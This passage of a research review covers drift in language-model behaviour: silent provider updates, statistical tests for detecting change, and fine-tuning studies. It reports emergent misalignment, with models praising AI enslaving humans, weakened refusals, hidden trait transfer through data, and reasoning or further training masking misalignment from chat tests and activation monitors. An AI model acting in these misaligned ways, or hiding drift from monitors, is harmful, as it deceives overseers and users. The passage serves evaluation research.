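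Fourteen conversations are not many, but chance is unlikely to produce such a large reversal. As a control, Kirgis and colleagues compared results for chatgpt-4o-latest from the same two periods, and its balance had hardly moved. If Kimi K2 or the grader had changed, GPT-4o's results would probably have changed too. OpenAI had never promised that the alias would stay the same. But anyone who relied in October on a safety score from August would have been badly misled, because the score was by then too pessimistic.

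A similar change interrupted *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. Google replaced the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while the researchers were designing their test. Attempts to persuade fell by about 50 percentage points on some of the most extreme topics, including physical violence, between the earlier versions and the one released in June 2025. The versions had different names, so the researchers could still match each result to its version.

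Naser (2026) tracked moral judgements across successive versions of 14 models, according to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). An earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit either its passengers or pedestrians. On a scale where 0 is indifference, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers by 0.7 in version 001 to favouring pedestrians by 0.7 in version 002. People favoured pedestrians by 0.1.

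The form of a question can affect a model's answers about as much as a change in its values would. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about 20 dilemmas in many equivalent forms, for example whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, almost entirely because it favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last. If an update removed that habit, the results of a test with only one form of each question would look like a change in the model's values. Huang found that letting models answer in their own words, and having another model classify the decision, largely avoids the problem.

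In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, which are open models they could run themselves. They gave each model 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in simulations with no real change. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations. A good score for one generation is therefore weak evidence about the next. Most of the tests were modified versions of the standard ones, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with published results.

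### A reversal that was probably a fault

A change in a dated snapshot would be more serious than any of these, because developers use snapshots to avoid such changes. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports one in gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

In Liu's experiment, an agent has 11 ways of approaching a task and a weight for each. In every round it picks one at random according to the weights, and a DeepSeek model writes one answer with that approach and another with a standard approach. GPT-4o judges which answer is better. The chosen approach's weight goes up if its answer wins and down if it loses. Liu trained the agent either on visual tasks alone or on text tasks followed by visual tasks, and measured how far apart the two sets of final weights were. A distance of zero means the text training had no effect on the final weights.

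In May 2026, eight runs gave results between 0.74 and 1.74, with a mean of 1.176. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same settings and got exactly zero in all eight runs. The same happened with the order of the tasks reversed. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update to GPT-4o.

Exact zeros are suspicious, though. The agent's choice of approach and the wording of DeepSeek's answers are both random, so two training runs should end with slightly different weights even if the judge has no preferences left. The weights will match exactly if neither run moved them from their starting values. The simplest explanation for that would be that the program received no usable verdicts, perhaps because requests failed or the software could not read the replies.

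Other details in the paper fit this explanation. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller's proxy. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave both an accuracy of zero and perfectly equal weights, and Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact". Exact zeros also appeared in 83% of 30 runs with a Qwen model as the judge and in 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers. The strongest evidence is that the strong effect returned when Liu tried the same GPT-4o snapshot through a different reseller on 27 June, with a mean of 1.254 and no zeros in five runs. If OpenAI had altered the snapshot after May, it must have restored it by 27 June.

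Liu's statistical test gives a probability below 0.0001 that chance produced the difference between May and June. This rules out chance but not a fault, since a broken connection can also produce a large, consistent difference. Counting the valid verdicts in each June run would probably show whether there was a fault. Without that count, a fault in the proxy or the software is more likely than a silent update.

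### The flip rate, and why it needs a null test

A simple way to summarise the difference between two versions is the flip rate, the chance that they treat the same request differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where x is a request drawn from the system's normal use and g_t(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. In practice a tester estimates D from a fixed set of requests. Abbas and colleagues point out that a flip isn't necessarily a failure, because the new outcome may be better. The flip rate also misses changes within one kind of outcome. If both versions answer a medical question but the second gives the wrong dose, D doesn't rise.

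A larger difficulty is that an unchanged model can respond differently to the same request. If it refuses a borderline request with probability p each time, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.5, the flip rate for that request is 50%. If an update then makes the model refuse every time, the flip rate between the old and new versions is also 50%, because the old version refuses only half the time. The flip rate alone therefore can't distinguish a large change from no change.

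The remedy is to run each version twice and subtract the average rate at which the versions disagree with themselves. If the new version refuses with probability q, then

D(old, new) − ½[D(old, old) + D(new, new)] = (p − q)².

This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with no change and 0.5 − ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 with the update. The subtraction works like the discrepancy in model equality testing, but uses disagreement instead of similarity.

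For GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey, the calculation is 27% − ½(2.8% + 7.0%) ≈ 22%. Each question can add at most 1 to the total, so, sampling error aside, the model's tendencies must have changed on at least 22% of the questions. On the medical exam, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers while its accuracy fell by only about four points, which suggests that it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. However, some of those changes may be noise, because Chen and colleagues gave no same-version figure for GPT-4 on the exam.

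The amount of noise to expect depends on what the tester counts as a difference. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and counted the different texts produced. GPT-4o mini produced about 24 different texts per 100 runs, and a small Llama model produced about nine. At temperature 0.7, almost every text was new. These figures overstate changes in behaviour, because two texts that differ by one word count as different even if they give the same advice.

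Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, show that noise can easily be mistaken for drift. They wanted to use a language model as a judge to rank ten candidates, and decided in advance that its rankings must agree at 0.99 or better when they sent identical requests the next day. Agreement was 0.78. In a follow-up experiment, agreement was 0.805 for requests repeated on the same day and 0.800 for those repeated on different days, so nearly all of the apparent overnight drift was ordinary variation rather than a change by the provider.

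Other providers did no better, with typical agreement across four of them ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. The task was especially hard because many of the candidates were almost exactly tied, so models should be steadier on clearer questions. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to give the same results whatever the batch size. This helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold when many requests arrived at once. A tester who collects the baseline at night and the comparison at noon could mistake the effect of a busy server for an update. Alternating the two sets of requests avoids this, provided both versions are still available.

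Some models are much more stable over time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sending the same prompts again after a month produced a statistically clear difference in two of 41 comparisons, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Elsewhere in the data, however, one result for Gemini 3.5 Flash moved by 29 percentage points (uncertainty range 12 to 45) when the researchers sent identical prompts again, and they collected that model's data again. They could easily have missed the change if they had looked only at the average across models.

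### How many tasks a comparison needs

A test battery also has to be large enough for the change it is meant to detect. Suppose a model completes 70% of programming tasks before an update and 67% after it. A drop of this size matters to users: the instruction that Anthropic removed from Claude Code in April 2026 had lowered scores on one test by 3%. With 80% power, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a separate random set of tasks for each version, the number needed per version is

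n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. For 70% and 67%,

n = 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760.

For a failure rate that doubles from 2% to 4%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140.

The tasks have to be independent. Six paraphrases of one question add much less information than six different questions, so Kaplan treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit.

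Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and some are hard, and when each version gets a different set, one may simply draw more of the hard ones. With the same tasks, this source of error cancels out. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, say nothing about which is better, so only the flips matter. The number of tasks is then roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × f / d²,

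where f is the share of tasks whose result flips and d is the difference in success rates. Suppose 6.5% of the programming tasks go from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. Then f is 10%, d is 3%, and the tester needs about 870 tasks instead of 3,760. In the second example, if 2.5% of tasks newly fail and 0.5% newly pass, f is 3% and the number falls from 1,140 to about 590.

The saving depends on how consistent the model's results are, because random flips also count towards f. If noise doubled f to 20% in the first example, the tester would need about 1,740 tasks. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the noise but costs more. Kaplan cites work by Wang (2025) in which pairing made tests several times more powerful.

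These numbers mean that anyone keeping a record must collect a large enough baseline before the old version disappears. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports an inconclusive comparison of a model's behaviour in two periods, with only 60 games of data from the earlier one. However many new games the researchers played, the margin of error could never fall below 0.025, because the uncertainty in the old data remained. Often it is impossible to collect more baseline data later. Four of the eight model endpoints used in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had been retired within ten weeks, so nobody could repeat the full study.

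### From a change in behaviour to its cause

A well-designed comparison can show that a service behaves differently on two dates, but not which layer changed. The reversal in gpt-5-chat-latest could have come from new weights, a new system prompt or a different safety filter, and the conversations would look the same in each case. The information that providers send with their replies is little help, since Zhu and Zhang found that none of the fields they recorded predicted how stable a service would be.

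The layers around a model can affect a system's behaviour about as much as the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues also tested ChatGPT by hand through its website, where most people use it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the website and the developer interface use the same models. Yet GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the developer interface as on the website, and it referred people to outside help 40 times as often on the website. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behaviour as GPT-5. A record based only on tests through the developer interface could therefore describe a system that few members of the public use.

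Even a known change of model can affect results through another component of the system. The search agent in the 2023 study scored 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 did not follow the answer format that the surrounding software expected. In one case GPT-4 found the right answer but the software returned an error. The rise to 37.8% in June therefore reflects how well the model worked with that software, as well as any improvement in the model itself.

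Outsiders can narrow down the cause of a change by adding controls. If a tester runs the same battery on an alias and a pinned snapshot and only the alias's scores change, the provider most likely redirected the alias. If both sets of scores change, the cause may be a component the alias and snapshot share, or the tester's own software. Running an open model on the tester's own computer helps distinguish these two causes, because its weights and settings stay fixed. If its scores also change, the fault is probably in the test. Liu's June runs lacked such a control. If the provider returns log probabilities, tracking them can also show which day the output changed.

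## Experiments that measure drift after fine-tuning and other modifications

In these experiments, researchers alter one part of a model and compare the altered copy with the original. Because they make the change themselves, they know what caused any difference in behaviour, whereas someone testing a hosted model from outside has to infer what its provider did. Most of these experiments have used fine-tuning, and they have repeatedly shown that training a model for one task can change its behaviour on others.

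### Why a change spreads

A language model has no separate compartment for medicine, programming or good manners. It draws on largely the same weights for every request. During fine-tuning, a program takes an example and nudges each weight in the direction that makes the desired answer more likely. One step changes the weights w by

Δw = −η ∇L(x),

where L(x) is the model's error on example x, ∇L(x) lists how steeply the error rises with each weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Now take some other behaviour f(x′), such as the log probability that the model refuses a dangerous request x′. The same step changes it by approximately

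Δf(x′) ≈ −η ∇f(x′) · ∇L(x).

The product on the right is zero only if no weight affects the responses to both prompts, or if the weights' effects cancel out. Training on one cookery example will barely affect whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but a fine-tuning run contains thousands of examples, and small effects in the same direction add up. LoRA does not avoid this, because the model uses the small matrices it adds to compute every answer.

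Researchers can look inside a model to see how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shifts on a separate set of test prompts. The training method affects how far a change spreads. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's internal representations of subjects outside the training data moved by about 11% on a measure of angle under ordinary fine-tuning, but by only about 5% under self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier predictions.

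### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Safety training works by adjusting these same weights, so later training can partly undo it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets with no harmful purpose, sent them 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm. Both models had become less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

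Both models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same weakness. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, Qwen's rate fell by 9 points, which could be chance. Kaplan used only 35 requests and had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Still, a clinic that fine-tunes a model on accurate advice might see its medical answers improve and not think to check whether it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

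The amount and type of training also affect drift. *Objective Matters* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B for traits such as narcissism after training on school mathematics. Most shifts were within the margin of error until the training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. When the training included a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, there was almost no shift, however long the training ran.

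### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated, harmless questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were much less affected. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and named it "emergent misalignment".

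Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, another from examples of complying with harmful requests, and a third from the same insecure code as the main model, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None became broadly misaligned in the way the main model did. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differed. The researchers concluded that the main model had learned the intent implied by the examples as well as the code in them.

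The rate of misaligned answers depended a good deal on which questions the researchers asked and how they asked them. Requiring answers in the form of Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6% rather than 20%. According to Kaplan, when Dickson (2025) trained nine open models on insecure code, only 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before the training.

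Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, did so in both runs. Three others did so in one run. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to shift more (correlation 0.67).

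The effect depends more on the subject of the training data than these results suggest, so most open models may not be safe from it. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the sentence test, although that test overlaps more with medical safety than with code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 40.7%. Llama 3.1 70B, a related model of the same size, was one of the models that insecure code had affected in only one run.

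The length of training may matter as well. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task, so stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping most of the task learning. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which learning the task and becoming misaligned overlapped too much to separate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as safe. A test of 720 sentence completions can miss a small shift, so a copy that passed may already have begun to change. Early stopping also failed for models trained on reckless medical advice, where misalignment always appeared before the model had learned 90% of the task. An entry that names the training data but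 not the number of training steps therefore omits something that can affect whether the model becomes misaligned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on prudent advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 prudent examples seemed to correct the model and protect it against the second round of risky training. But the prudent answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. A provider that retrains a faulty model and sees its scores recover could be misled in the same way.

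Most of these studies report one overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much such a rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, making 104 altered models, and tested eight behaviours with 3,202 questions. For each behaviour they calculated the shift as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

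where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. If a model deceives in 60% of the tests before and 77% after, the shift is 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible score.

Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and control models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect damage to its abilities, which fell by 6.7 points. Qwen's near-zero shift may be due to its unusual design, which meant that the training adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Model size made no clear difference, but the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mainly from models above 200 billion.

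Betley's eight questions gave a fair idea of how much a model had changed overall, but a poor idea of which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. A single score in a maintenance record could therefore hide large changes in particular behaviours.

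A description of the training data may not be enough to predict the result of fine-tuning either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. An inspector reading that dataset would find nothing wrong, so a record of fine-tuning also has to include which model produced the data.

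### Kaplan's measurements with known doses

If a study reports that misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, a reader needs to know whether the test can detect so small a change. By the formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 4,050 independent answers from each version. Asking the same eight questions hundreds of times does not provide that many independent answers. Kaplan therefore set out to measure the precision of a drift test before using it.

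The test covers two traits, with 30 questions in six paraphrases for each, or 180 prompts per trait. The self-interest questions test whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't require. The oversight questions test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contains the 35 harmful requests mentioned above. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies the replies. Kaplan's main measure is the aligned rate, the share of replies classified as aligned. Drift is the change in that rate, in percentage points.

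For the null test, each model answered every question twice. Across 40 versions, the signed difference between the two sets of self-interest scores averaged 0.6 points, and the difference in either direction was typically about 3 points. It was statistically significant in two of the 40 versions, as many as expected by chance. Classifying the same replies again gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise therefore came from variation in the models' replies, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better classifier.

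Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, which the test would catch 80% of the time. This threshold was about 3 points on self-interest for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95% of them were aligned. For Qwen with reasoning off, and for Llama, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

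Kaplan then created drift in measured amounts. Each model trained on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The version trained only on correct answers served as the reference, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Self-interest drifted as follows, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
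|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen looked unchanged until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed drift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers, although the result at 25% could still be noise. At 75%, the best estimate was a fall of 30 points with reasoning off and about one point with it on. A fall of more than about 3 points with reasoning on was unlikely. The model trained at that share also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

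A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before it finished. Kaplan checked whether the model was reaching a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then giving an acceptable answer, and found this in fewer than 2% of replies.

Kaplan offers three explanations for why reasoning reduced the drift. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly the way the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the original safety training more chance to influence the answer. Finally, reasoning pushed every version towards a perfect score, which left less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence seemed to remove some of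 the drift, but less than real reasoning did. This fits a mixture of the first two explanations. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help to separate them.

Whatever the cause, the reasoning setting belongs in any record of a test. A score with reasoning on does not apply to the same model with reasoning off, and operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Anthropic made a milder change of this kind when it lowered the default effort in Claude Code. Since 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift at the 75% dose, going from high to medium effort would probably expose much less drift than switching reasoning off.

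The test also had to score each trait separately. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score of the fully harmful version of Qwen fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Changing the training subject to risky financial advice moved Llama's self-interest score by 41 points. It moved Qwen's by 6 points with reasoning on, but this shift disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position. Putting 100 harmful medical answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no measurable drift in Qwen, though the model ran out of tokens before answering 55 of the 790 test questions.

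These results come from two open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and drift may not be hidden in the same way in larger models. Most doses had only one training run, so the dose at which drift becomes visible could be somewhat above or below 90%. Kaplan also caused the drift on purpose, with far more harmful data than a careful company would use by accident, and did not test any provider's real updates. Two AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they look like tests, although answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more than the rest. It may matter more that all the questions are chat questions. In work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Kaplan cites, further safety training made a misaligned model appear sound in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

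### Reading the model's internal state

A researcher with access to a model's activations can look for drift without relying on its answers. One method uses persona vectors, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and takes the difference between the average activations. This gives a direction d for the trait:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

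where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages. Later, the researcher runs neutral prompts through a fine-tuned copy and measures how far its average activation has moved along d. Persona vectors also work in the other direction: adding one to a model's activations makes the trait stronger.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven such directions, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and took readings every ten training steps, using 115 neutral prompts. They then trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. On three datasets it had not seen, it missed four of 217 dangerous copies (1.8%) and raised false alarms over five of 251 safe ones (2.0%).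 All five false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. A monitor based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of dangerous copies and raised false alarms over 25.5% of safe ones. Training loss, the figure engineers normally watch during fine-tuning, missed 47% of dangerous copies.

The method gives little advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its alarm at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test. It was earlier in four runs and later in four. Once calibrated, the monitor takes fewer resources to run than the behavioural test because it needs no written answers or judge.

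The monitor's calibration also did not carry over to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best version missed every dangerous copy until Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it for that model, and it still missed 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this. Anyone who uses such a monitor therefore needs to start with a model that is not already misaligned.

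Kaplan applied the same code to Qwen's fine-tuned versions. The power-seeking reading had moved 20% of the way to its final value at a dose of 25%, 49% at 50% and 71% at 75%. The readings thus showed the change that reasoning had kept out of the answers. But training on correct medical advice had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model more self-interested. A large reading alone therefore shows only that something has changed. Nghiem and colleagues had the same problem when they trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, one on dangerous answers and the other on harmless answers. In Llama, the harmless training caused 72% as much internal movement as the dangerous training, but almost no misaligned answers. The pattern of movement across all seven traits distinguished the two cases much better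 than the total movement did.

Not every internal signal reliably tracks changes in behaviour. Earlier researchers had reported that the direction of LoRA's added weights turns abruptly when misalignment begins. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first phase of their training but not in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed in those too.

Internal readings require access to a model's weights or at least its activations. Providers have that access to their own models, and anyone can have it to an open model, but a customer of GPT-6.2 Astra or an outside evaluator with ordinary access does not. A behavioural test requires only permission to send prompts. Kaplan found that Qwen's answers with reasoning off closely tracked the internal readings, so an outsider can get much of the same information by testing a model with reasoning on and with it off, if the provider allows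 reasoning to be switched off.

### Lower precision and better averages

When a host quantises a model, nobody chooses which behaviours the rounding will affect, and an average score is a poor way to find out. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored only 0.4 points below the original, or four fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. The copy might have got four more questions wrong and changed nothing else, or it might have got 54 newly wrong and 50 newly right. The score would be the same either way, but a company whose product depends on some of the 54 would notice the difference.

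Kaplan first developed the calibrated method in an earlier paper on how cost-saving measures such as lower precision affect answer quality. That version also compared the two models question by question and included a null test. Kaplan decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 would count as none. Such a limit is more useful for deciding whether a quantised copy still matches its baseline than a finding of no significant difference, since a small test rarely detects one.

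Updates meant as improvements raise the same problem. Suppose a new version raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 84% by getting 7% of questions newly right and 3% newly wrong. Customers build products around tasks that the old version did well, so the new errors affect them more than the gains do, even though the provider can truthfully announce a better model. Of the questions that the old version got right, the new one gets 3 in 80 wrong, or 3.75%. If a company relies on 50 such tasks and each independently has that chance of breaking, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9625⁵⁰, or about 85%.

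Published results seldom allow this calculation because they give totals rather than individual answers, but they sometimes set limits. On the medical licensing exam, GPT-4 changed 12.2% of its answers between the two snapshots of 2023, and its accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The share of answers that went from right to wrong must therefore have been between 4.2% and 8.2%. It was 4.2% if no wrong answer became right, and 8.2% if no wrong answer was replaced by another wrong answer. A tester needs the old version's answer to each question to get an exact figure or identify the affected questions.

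## What AI providers publish about changes after release

Customers who suspect that a model has changed usually look first at what its provider has published. Providers publish a great deal, but much more of it covers launches, prices and retirements than changes in the behaviour of models already in use.

Abraham and Bucknall measured this with their Silent Updates Scorecard. Working from public documents and ordinary developer access, they asked 29 questions about each of nine providers. Some questions carry more than one point, so the maximum is 37. The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta restricted access to its service for part of the study, which made some of its practices hard to check. The answers to particular questions are more informative than the totals:

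| What the provider offers or publishes | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Figures from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to pin a snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in how individual versions behave | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changes that affect safety, marked as such | 2 of 9 |
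| The exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Nearly all the providers announce new models, but fewer than half explain how an existing model's behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall put the number that do at four in their text and three in their coding, so the exact figure is uncertain.

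### How reliable the survey is

One person scored all nine providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not score the providers independently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), a larger survey, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about openness, with two people scoring every answer independently. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores (10.6%). At that rate, a second scorer would have disagreed with about 27 of the nine providers' roughly 260 scores. This could easily change the order of OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic, which are within three points of each other, but would be unlikely to bring Meta near the top.

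A researcher can also overlook documents. Six companies did not send the Index a report, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 questions. Some of the scorecard's zeros may therefore mean only that the scorer did not find the right page. The zeros that all nine providers share are more trustworthy, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples to each.

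The scorecard measures disclosure rather than drift, so a provider that changed its model every week and announced each change could score higher than one that never changed anything and published nothing.

The Index rates some of the same practices more favourably. Wan and colleagues credited all 13 companies with a changelog, and the average score for openness about releases was 69%, among the highest for any topic. But at least six companies (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. The average for "post-deployment monitoring" was 43%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero. The seven questions under that heading cover topics such as rewards for finding flaws, reports of misuse and ways to send feedback, but none covers changes in a model's behaviour. A company could therefore get full marks, as IBM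 did, and still update its model without announcing it.

The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter, so the fall is weak evidence that companies had become more secretive. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining interest. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

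### From a safety test to the model in service

Abraham and Bucknall use the term "chain of custody" for the links between a published safety evaluation and the model that answers customers. In a criminal case, the term means the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, which lets a court trust that it is the same item the police found. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether the latest safety document from each of nine providers identified the exact model tested, whether outsiders could still call that model, and whether they could repeat the tests from the description. They found no provider with a complete chain.

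OpenAI published a lot about GPT-5, including a forty-page system card with safety scores for several variants, such as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But developers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI does not say in the card which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor might guess from the date that this snapshot is close to the version tested, and could well be right, but has no way to check.

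The chain also includes the provider's usage policy, because some safety tests count how often a model helps with things the policy forbids. OpenAI and the other eight providers each apply their policy to the whole service, not to particular versions of a model. Rewriting the policy can therefore change a model's score, just as revising the Model Spec can.

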